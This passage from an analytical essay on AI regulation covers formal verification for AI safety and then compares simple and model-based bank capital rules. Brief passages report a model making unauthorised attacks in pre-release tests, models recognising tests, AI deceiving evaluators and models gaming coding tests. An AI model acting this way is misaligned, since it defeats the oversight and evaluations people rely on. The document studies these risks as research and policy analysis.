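However, OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard itself, and doing better than the previous model may not be demanding. On the same day, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra from before its release. The model made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 when the filters that block such activity were switched off. OpenAI released it anyway. If each model only has to match the one before, a poor result that the company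 once accepted becomes the standard for the next release.

Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the new version may have passed partly by luck or because it was better at recognising tests. To tell which, a regulator would need to know how many versions OpenAI tested and what changed between them. It would also need results from tests that OpenAI hadn't used while trying to fix the model.

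## Formal guarantees

A formal guarantee would hold under all the conditions it covers, even for the one prompt in a billion that random tests miss and for a model that behaves differently when it no longer detects a test. Researchers have proved useful properties of small neural networks and some important software, but nobody has yet proved anything like "this chatbot will never help someone build a weapon".

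### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general plan for closing that gap with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, and produces a certificate that others can check.

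Suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives a hospital patient a drug. Each hour the patient's body removes some of the drug, and then the pump gives a new dose. The specification is that the drug's concentration in the blood must never exceed 10 milligrams per litre. In the world model, the body removes at least 10 percent of the drug every hour. The verifier blocks any dose that would raise the concentration by more than 1 milligram per litre.

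If the concentration is now c, the highest it can be after the next dose is 0.9c + 1. When c is 10, that comes to

0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10

and when c is lower, the result is lower too. A patient who starts within the limit therefore stays within it, however long the treatment lasts. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its doses. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, or even one that is trying to poison the patient, because every dose has to pass the verifier first.

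The world model also needs to give only a range that should include the true rate at which the body removes the drug. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a conservative overapproximation. A wider range is safer but more restrictive. To cover patients who remove only 5 percent of the drug an hour, the verifier would have to halve the maximum dose, which might be too little to treat anyone else.

If the engineers keep the 10 percent assumption and the pump treats someone with failing kidneys who removes only 5 percent of the drug, 14 maximum doses would take the concentration over the limit. The specification could be wrong too. A pump that never gives any drug satisfies it, so the engineers would also need to specify a minimum, and even then the patient might be allergic to the drug. The proof would still be correct in all these cases.

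### From certainty to a bounded probability

Guarantees come in different strengths. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes three in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*:

| Guarantee | What it establishes | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a property | The property holds in every case the world model allows | The concentration never exceeds 10 |
| Sound bound | The probability of a violation is no higher than a stated number | At most one patient in 1,000 ever exceeds 10 |
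| Convergence | An estimate would reach a correct bound if the computer ran for long enough | The current estimate is one in 1,000, but it could still be wrong |

Only the first two give a regulator a number to rely on today. An estimate that would eventually become right if the computation kept running may be badly wrong when it stops, for instance because the search has not yet found a rare kind of failure.

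Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Informal testing is at level 1, a standard set of tests at level 2, and automated attacks on the model at levels 4 and 5. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, so the evaluations that AI companies now publish fall well short. They rank world models and specifications on similar scales. A world model could be a simulator that is itself an opaque neural network, or a set of equations fully audited by experts. Even a flawless proof about the opaque simulator would provide little assurance, because nobody could tell how far the simulator differs from reality.

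They also give a simple formula for a world model that is sometimes wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε in each step, a system with a proof covering n steps is safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the pump's world model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given hour. The guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 99.8 percent over a day but only about 42 percent over a year. One remedy is to grant the guarantee for a short period, after which the system must either pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. However, the engineers still need a value for ε. If they estimate it by observing patients, the guarantee depends on a statistical bound and its sampling assumptions.

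### Proofs about small neural networks

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had a table of advice that was too large for aircraft computers, so they trained 45 small networks of 300 neurons each to replace it. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues showed how to prove that these networks follow certain rules. One rule is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network should never report that the way is clear.

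Each neuron adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If we knew which neurons were passing on zero, the network would reduce to a simple linear formula, and a computer could easily check whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 neurons with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that fixes a neuron's state only when necessary, which rules out huge numbers of combinations at once. If it finishes without finding an input that breaks the rule, that proves none exists. For some networks and rules it did find one, which is also useful to the designers.

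Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Every known method for such problems can take exponentially longer as the network grows, although many cases are much easier than the worst one. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 30 million times as many. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, concluded that formal verification still had "serious scalability challenges".

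The ACAS Xu proofs also show only that certain sensor readings always lead to certain recommendations. To prove that two aircraft will not collide, engineers would need a world model that covers the sensors, the aircraft's response and the other pilot's actions.

**Randomised smoothing** works on much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in 2019. To classify an image, a computer makes many copies, adds random noise to each and takes the label that the network gives most often. If that label wins on a fraction p of noisy copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change to the image smaller than the radius R can alter the result:

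R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, a shift of 2.33 standard deviations cuts the winning label's share from 99 percent to 50 percent, and any smaller shift leaves it with a majority. This is a theorem, but testers have to estimate p by sampling. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is at least 0.99, they would need 299 noisy copies that all get the same label.

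However, a radius of 1.16 is very small. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate does not cover that change. More noise would increase the radius, but it would also make the images harder to recognise.

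*Science of Safe AI* makes the same criticism of this whole line of research. Researchers prove that a network resists tiny numerical changes, but real cameras have to cope with rain, fog and objects that people have altered. Language is harder still, because rewording a request can change every word without changing what the person wants. A certificate for small changes would be little evidence that a chatbot can handle the kind of rewordings that made chatbots fail in Angell and colleagues' experiments.

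### The cost of verified software

Ordinary software is easier to verify than a neural network because people wrote it to follow explicit rules. The most famous example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its code meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, but the proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. At that rate, a program with 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

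*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the result as a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. In *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann recounts that the American defence research agency DARPA put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and that they withstood sustained attack by professional hackers. But she notes that proof has historically scaled poorly to larger systems.

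Klein and colleagues had to assume in their proof that the hardware worked as described, but attackers can make that assumption false. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that hackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance changes the data in neighbouring rows. The proof remains valid because it applies only to a computer whose memory keeps what programs store in it.

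A verified kernel can stop an AI system from reading another program's memory, but not from giving dangerous advice to a user it is allowed to talk to.

### The argument for provable safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI that is smarter than people. Such a system might find a weakness that no tester thought of, deceive its evaluators or persuade its guards. But however intelligent it is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. People could also easily check its proofs, so they could accept work from an AI they did not trust.

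"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using neural networks to discover useful methods, then having AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code that comes with a proof of its safety. The paper takes this route because the inner workings of a large language model are too messy to verify directly. Computer chips would not run powerful programs without such a proof, and other dangerous equipment would have similar safeguards. In the paper's example, a terrorist group wants to design a virus with AI, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat the safeguards on all three.

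The argument is weakest where it claims that this is the only path. Even if only a proof can give certainty, society accepts aircraft and medicines without certainty. Tegmark and Omohundro could fairly reply that aircraft don't look for ways around their safety systems. Their plan would still need every maker of powerful chips to cooperate, and rewriting the abilities of a modern chatbot as ordinary code is far beyond anything researchers have managed.

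### What the proof leaves out

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports "substantial skepticism" at the workshop that led to it about formally verifying AI, because some modern systems are so complex. It also notes that people often struggle to specify in advance what they want from an AI system.

Harm is very hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the world model would have to include an enormous range of facts. A weaker rule would forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but checking compliance would require finding out what the chatbot believes. Developers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable system may learn to satisfy that measure while still causing harm.

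Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the most detailed version of the other objections. He starts with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain faults. They proved nothing about the landing, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

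He then considers what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proofs would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

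Some limits on formal guarantees are mathematical. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental barriers, not just practical ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that any sound verification system has cases it cannot settle, however fast the computer, because a single case can contain more information than the system's rules can handle. These limits are less of a problem for regulators because a verifier can refuse to certify anything it cannot prove safe, and developers can then design systems that are easy to check. The drawback is that some safe systems will never get a certificate.

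### Replies, and narrower claims

Ammann replies to Dickson that a world model has to be correct but doesn't have to be complete. The only fact the pump model needs to include about the patient's cells is that the body removes at least 10 percent of the drug each hour. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If a blood test showed that the drug was building up too fast, the monitor could switch control to a simpler backup system before the patient came to harm.

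One commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to think that anyone could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties this way, and added that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. The objection to the monitor is mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional on the world model and the monitor checks whether that condition still holds. The doubt about specification and verification is stronger. Another reader asked how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, which a proof would need to rule out manipulation. A model broad enough to include every way people might react would probably have to allow for almost anything, and a verifier using it would block nearly every sentence.

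Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, the world must be predictable enough for a good world model to exist. But a safety proof has to cover every plan that might work, while the AI needs to predict only how one successful plan will unfold. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in a formal model these are at least written down where a regulator can challenge them.

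The most convincing reply is to prove less. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted location, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could give a synthesiser a list of dangerous sequences and prove that its software rejects any order containing a long enough match. The proof would not require simulating the human body, because it only concerns comparing strings of letters. The check would not stop someone from ordering a new virus that isn't on the list, or from buying short pieces and joining them together.

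A reader of Dickson's essay complained that he had attacked the ambitious claim and ignored this modest one. The complaint is only partly fair, because elsewhere in the same paper Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "bioengineering agent" that would verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. This would require a model of how molecular structures cause disease, and Dickson's objection applies in full.

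Narrow proofs could already be useful in AI regulation. EU law requires providers of the largest models to protect those models against theft, and a company could prove that its storage software releases a model only to someone with valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro say this kind of specification is quite easy to write. The regulator would still have to ask what happens if a thief steals an employee's password, because the thief would then have valid credentials.

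### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. They wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted something like this. They reported that AI could automatically prove 56.5 percent of the theorems from one formal library in 2020 and 82.6 percent in 2022. They expected AI to take over the two hardest steps in making verified software, writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does.

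This greatly weakens the objection that proofs cost too much. If AI can do most of the work that took Klein and colleagues 20 person-years, companies could verify many programs that nobody would have bothered to verify before. Proofs also help with AI systems that cheat. A model can pass an ordinary coding test by writing code that works only on the test cases, but a proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people can inspect the checker even if they could never read the proof.

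However, the mathematical successes are a poor guide to how hard it will be to write the specification. Mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement of each problem years before anyone proved it. Software rarely comes with such a statement, even for simple tasks. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and specifies that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the AI could prove it. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most people would quickly notice that this requirement was missing, but a specification for a power grid or a hospital could run to thousands of lines, with gaps that are much harder to see.

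Ammann expects that, as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking AI to help by criticising a specification or finding cases in which two versions give different answers. But people would then rely on the AI's judgment about what might go wrong, and no proof checker can confirm that it has mentioned everything important.

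Other parts of the specification are political. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whose interests count, which is also the first stage of Levy and Perl's plan for certifying AI by sampling. A regulator that accepted proofs would therefore need to set or approve the specification. It would also need evidence that the verified program is the one running. Ammann lists getting this evidence as an unsolved problem, along with checking a proof without exposing a company's secrets.

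### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act only when its outputs came with a safety guarantee. The programme would then show that the gatekeeper worked in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped the demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with a gatekeeper.

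In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million part of the programme that would have paid one organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' ordinary models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have most of the abilities ARIA needed. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later also dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

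Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and in her plan of May 2026 she concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, it is committing £20 million to teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent group attacks what they produce in each sprint. ARIA is still accepting proposals and had not named the first-round winners when it last updated its page.

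ARIA set out to guarantee that AI systems behave safely and is now mostly using AI to make other software secure. This is a sensible use of the technology, but a different goal. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed work of this kind in his talk but said it was no substitute for making AI itself safe. Secure software could still limit the damage, since a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra should find fewer ways into a network built from verified components.

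Other researchers have reached a similar view of what is practical. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, companies and governments, said that current methods could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave. The 2026 revision, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, kept that judgment and added that the methods were neither common nor practical for such systems. It still recommended more research, including on proofs about the code that AI writes and the software that contains it. The revision also changed the hoped-for result from quantitative assurances of "safety" to assurances of "safety-related properties".

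## Bank capital: a simple ratio against internal risk models

Bank regulators have used both crude numbers and detailed models for decades. The financial crisis that began in 2007 let researchers compare the two by checking banks' pre-crisis results on each measure against which banks failed.

### Two ratios for one bank

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits it has kept. The bank owes this money to nobody, so capital absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Suppose a bank has $50 million of capital and these assets:

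| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $200 million | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $400 million | 50% | $200 million |
| Company loans | $400 million | 100% | $400 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | | $600 million |

The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, here 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5 percent. If the assets lose more than 5 percent of their value, the bank is insolvent. The ratio counts a dollar of government bonds the same as a dollar lent to a struggling company.

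The risk-weighted ratio divides capital by risk-weighted assets instead, which gives 50 ÷ 600, or 8.3 percent. The weights in the table come from Basel I, a 1988 international agreement that set a minimum of 8 percent, so this bank would pass.

A bank can look much safer on one ratio than on the other. If this bank borrowed another $1 billion to buy government bonds, its risk-weighted ratio would stay at 8.3 percent, but its leverage ratio would fall to 2.5 percent.

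### Letting banks set the weights

Basel I required $8 of capital for every $100 lent to a company, however risky the company was. Riskier companies pay more interest, so banks had a reason to keep the riskiest loans and get rid of the safest. Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to fix this by letting banks calculate their required capital with their own risk models, subject to approval by their regulators.

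The basic version had three steps, as Aikman, Galesic and colleagues explain in *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2021). The bank sorted its borrowers into grades from safest to riskiest. It then estimated the probability that a borrower in each grade would default within a year. A formula in the accord converted that probability into a capital requirement, which was meant to cover losses in all but one year in 1,000. In a more advanced version, banks also estimated how much they would lose on each default.

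For a typical company loan of $100, the formula requires about $7.40 of capital if the bank estimates a 1 percent probability of default, and about $5.60 if it estimates 0.5 percent. A bank that halved its estimate could therefore cut the capital it holds against the loan by about a quarter. Supervisors were supposed to spot-check the models but otherwise "leave banks to get on with it", in the words of GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*.

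The rules also became far more complicated. Basel I was 30 pages long and Basel II was 347. According to *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), the number of calculations a large bank needed to work out its capital ratio rose from fewer than ten to several million.

### Why a crude rule can predict better

It seems obvious that a model with more information should predict better than one with less. This is true if the modeller already knows the right probabilities, but banks have to estimate them from limited data. Aikman and colleagues divide a model's prediction error into three parts:

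error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a model's average prediction, taken over many possible samples of data, is from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the error that no model could remove. A crude rule tends to have a large bias because it leaves things out. A detailed model usually has less bias, but if the sample is small, it will overfit, which means it fits the accidents of that sample as well as the real pattern.

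Aikman and colleagues illustrate overfitting with a curve based on daily temperatures in London. The true curve was a cubic, and modellers saw only 30 noisy points from it. Very wiggly curves passed closest to those points, but the cubic best predicted the rest of the year. Even a quadratic, which has the wrong shape, predicted better than a curve with ten powers of the date.

Loan defaults are a harder case, because most of the information comes from rare bad years. Suppose 0.5 percent of a bank's borrowers default in a normal year, but 10.5 percent default in one year out of 20. The long-run average is then 1 percent. A bank that looks at the last five years has a 77 percent chance of seeing no bad year, in which case it will estimate 0.5 percent. If its data include one bad year, it will estimate 2.5 percent. A regulator who assumed 1.3 percent for every bank would always be 0.3 percentage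 points too high, but that is a smaller error than the bank's in either case.

The best-known example comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose the mix of assets with the best trade-off between risk and return. His method requires estimates of each asset's average return and of how the assets move together, a total of 350 estimates for 25 assets. The crude alternative, 1/N, splits the money equally among N assets and requires no estimates.

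Markowitz split his retirement savings equally, following the rule known as 1/N. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 optimising models on seven datasets, and none of the models was consistently better. Using figures typical of the American stock market, they also calculated that Markowitz's own method would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use about 120 months.

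The leverage ratio resembles 1/N because it gives every asset the same weight. But the investment result does not show that the leverage ratio measures a bank's safety well. Investors in the comparison chose among assets that were all reasonable to hold, and other traders did not adapt to exploit their rule.

### The 2012 test

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros tested the leverage ratio in "The Dog and the Frisbee", a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant, and they argued that regulators also needed simpler rules.

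One study examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. It counted a bank as failed if the authorities wound it up or the government had to intervene, which happened to 37 of them. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference, but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different.

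Haldane and Madouros then used a regression to estimate how each ratio related to the odds of failure. Each extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 30 percent lower odds of failure, and this hardly changed when they added the risk-weighted ratio. The risk-weighted ratio had no significant effect, alone or alongside the leverage ratio. The leverage ratio remained significant after they controlled for economic growth, credit and the current account in each bank's home country.

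On a smaller group of 45 banks, they tried different measures of capital. The simplest, a bank's stock market value divided by its unweighted assets, explained about ten times as much of the variation in failure as the official risk-weighted ratio.

The second test covered about 8,500 American banks with federal deposit insurance, most of them small and local. Here the ranking reversed:

| | Large global banks | Insured American banks |
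|---|---|---|
| Banks in the sample | About 100 | About 8,500 |
| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Did the leverage ratio predict failure? | Yes | No |
| Did the risk-weighted ratio predict failure? | No | Yes |

When Haldane and Madouros put the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio into one regression for the American banks, a higher leverage ratio went with a higher chance of failure. This is because, of two banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with more capital per dollar of assets must also hold assets with higher risk weights on average. For these banks, the weights evidently contained useful information.

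### Why the ranking reversed

Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. The first is that American banks were already subject to a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. This would be a case of Goodhart's law. The second is that small banks have simpler businesses, so regulators can set reasonably accurate risk weights for them.

To help decide, they tested whether complicated models predicted failure well even among small banks. Their model used five indicators, covering capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They estimated it on random samples of the American banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, the model predicted worse than any of its five indicators alone, and worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failure. With 1,000 banks, it predicted better than that assumption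 but still worse than the liquidity indicator alone.

This is a good demonstration of overfitting but weak evidence about the reversal. Only about 5 percent of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 would contain around five failures, far too few to estimate the effects of five indicators. The test also compared one indicator with several, whereas the puzzle was about two single ratios.

Later studies support both explanations. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) examined 417 American bank failures between 2008 and 2012. Leverage was the better predictor for large banks and risk-weighted capital for small ones. All these banks were subject to a leverage minimum, so Goodhart's law alone cannot explain why the better predictor depended on size.

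Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found evidence for Goodhart's law in a sample of 76 large banks worldwide. Leverage was the best single predictor of bank failure overall, but in North America, where regulators already limited it, the risk-weighted ratio did better. They caution that the regions may have differed in other ways. Their result is also hard to reconcile with Yang's, since both concern large banks under a leverage rule. So few of those banks failed that either result could be partly due to chance.

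### What the test did not cover

The risk-weighted ratios in Haldane and Madouros's test did not come from complex models, although they presented their results as a warning about such models. Aikman and colleagues point out that banks still reported these ratios under Basel I at the end of 2006, with only a few categories of risk. The test therefore compared a very crude rule with a fairly crude one. It is good evidence against Basel I's weights but provides little direct evidence about Basel II.

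The comparison was also uneven. Most countries had regulated the risk-weighted ratio since Basel I, but few had regulated leverage, so banks had spent years learning to improve their risk-weighted ratios and had little reason to manipulate their leverage ratios.

Even where the leverage ratio did better, it misclassified many banks. Aikman and colleagues extended the test to 116 banks and found that the best cut-off was a leverage ratio of 4.15 percent. This cut-off flagged 74 percent of the banks that failed, but also 35 percent of those that survived. The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue, had a ratio of only 1.7 percent, well below the cut-off. The American bank Wachovia was above it at 5.6 percent, but had lent heavily to risky mortgage borrowers, a risk the ratio does not measure.

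The historical record contains no direct test of Basel II's models, so Aikman and colleagues simulated one. They used records of corporate defaults from 1920 to 2011 to generate 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long, for a typical British bank's company loans. A simulated bank using Basel II's models estimated default probabilities from the previous five years. Its losses exceeded its capital ten times as often as Basel II was designed to allow, while a bank using Basel I's fixed weights never ran out of capital.

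The fixed weights had an advantage because they required about 50% more capital than the models. But when Aikman and colleagues adjusted a similar set of fixed weights to require the same average amount as the models, the fixed weights still did better. The models required too little capital after quiet years and too much after a crisis. When they used about 20 years of data, failures fell to the intended rate. The models did better on the riskiest loans, though they required two to three times as much capital for those loans as the fixed weights did.

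### When a simple rule gets risk wrong

Joseph Noss and David Murphy, also at the Bank of England, replied to Haldane in 2017 in *The Dog and the Boomerang*. They accepted that parts of Basel II had loopholes but argued that some risks are too complicated for a simple rule.

Their example is a portfolio of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, in this case interest rates. Suppose a bank has one contract that gains $2 million if interest rates rise by a percentage point and another that loses $1.9 million. The contracts largely offset, or hedge, each other, so the bank gains only $100,000 if rates rise and loses about as much if they fall. A second bank has two contracts of the same size, but both lose money if rates rise, for a total loss of $3.9 million.

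In 2012 regulators chose a simple rule for derivatives held through clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and pay if one side defaults. The rule set capital at a fixed percentage of the contracts' total face value. It had worked for small portfolios of bets in one direction, but it required a huge amount of capital for large hedged portfolios that had never suffered material losses. Regulators worried that banks would stop using clearing houses, which could have made the financial system less safe.

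A simple rule can also require too little capital. Suppose the regulator lets all gains and losses from a rise in interest rates cancel completely. The first bank would then look almost free of risk. But if its first contract depends on the two-year rate and its second on the three-year rate, the two-year rate could fall while the three-year rate rises, and the bank would lose on both. A more detailed rule that tracked the rates separately would require more capital.

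The replacement rule sorts interest rate contracts into three groups by maturity (less than one year, one to five years, and more than five years) and lets gains in one group partly offset losses in another. This is more complicated than a single percentage but has few enough numbers for regulators to set sensibly. Noss and Murphy make a convincing case against simplicity for its own sake, but their preferred rule is much closer in detail to Basel I than to a bank's internal model with thousands of estimates.

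### How models understated risk

Overfitting makes a bank's risk estimates erratic but does not by itself lower their average. The bank has a reason to lower them, because lower estimates reduce the capital it must hold. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's records of individual loans to test whether this incentive affected the estimates.

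Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study chose to use their own models. Regulators approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years. A company might therefore have loans from two banks in the same year, one in a portfolio where the bank's estimate already determined its capital requirement and one in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the probability that this company would default within a year.

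Banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined capital requirements, which cut the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The comparison is persuasive because a recession or a company's bad luck would affect both estimates equally.

The pattern also fits the banks' incentives. Banks that were short of capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company, and the understatement was worst for safe-looking borrowers, for whom a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Loans under the approved models also had higher average interest rates (8.8 percent against 7.9 percent), so the banks seem to have known that these loans were risky and charged for it.

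In every year from 2008 to 2012, borrowers assessed with approved models defaulted at a higher rate than the banks had estimated. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

The understatement was probably not fraud, since banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. It was larger for loans made after the reform, perhaps because loan officers had less reason to record bad news that the formula did not require. The approved models were also better than the unapproved ones at ranking borrowers by default risk, so a regulator who checked only the ranking would have been satisfied even though the estimates were too low overall.

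The reform also favoured the largest banks, since only they could afford to build the models. These banks increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept the fixed weights.

### How banks can game the simple ratio

Adjusting a risk model does not improve a bank's leverage ratio, but the bank can still take more risk under the rule by changing what it owns. With a 3 percent minimum, it needs $3 of capital for every $100 of assets, whether those are government bonds or loans to struggling companies. If the minimum limits how much it can grow, the bank can raise its profits by replacing the bonds with the loans.

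Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2024), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, found evidence that a leverage minimum encourages the banks it constrains to take more risk, but that the benefit of the extra capital outweighs this. Their theoretical model predicted both effects, and data from a large sample of EU banks supported them.

Banks can also raise their reported ratio by shrinking just before they report, much as an AI developer can stop training just below a compute threshold. Suppose a bank has $28 million of capital and $1 billion of assets, for a ratio of 2.8 percent. On the last day of the quarter it sells $100 million of bonds and uses the money to repay short-term loans, so it reports a ratio of 3.1 percent. The next day it borrows the money again and buys the bonds back. A few months before it collapsed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used a similar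 method to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of a quarter.

Banks have long used this trick, and regulators have long tried to counter it. In 1869, American regulators began asking national banks to report on surprise dates. The American leverage ratio now uses average assets over the quarter, which would put the bank in the example at 2.8 percent. Averaging is a simple way to defeat a one-day trick, but it does not stop banks from moving into riskier assets.

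### The leverage minimum and the output floor

Since each ratio has a different weakness, regulators have increasingly required banks to meet both. Buckmann and colleagues tested a combination of the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding on their 76 banks, flagging any bank that fell below the cut-off on at least one of the three. The combination gave fewer false alarms than any single measure when the target was to catch more than 80 percent of failures. For lower targets, leverage alone did just as well.

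The combination also needed less demanding cut-offs. To catch 85 percent of the failures, it needed a leverage cut-off of 4.15 percent, compared with 5 percent for leverage alone.

Basel III, the package that followed the crisis, added a leverage minimum of 3 percent. Haldane and Madouros thought this was too low. They estimated that about 4 percent would have given the best balance of errors in the crisis, and that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 percent to guard against failure.

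The final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, also limited how much banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Under its output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 percent of what the regulator's standard weights would give. A brief from SUERF (2023), a European association for financial research, described the final accord as a step towards simplicity.

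The bank from the start of this section shows how the rules fit together. The standard weights give it $600 million of risk-weighted assets. Suppose its own models give only $350 million. At a minimum of 8 percent, each rule would require a different amount of capital:

| Rule | Calculation | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
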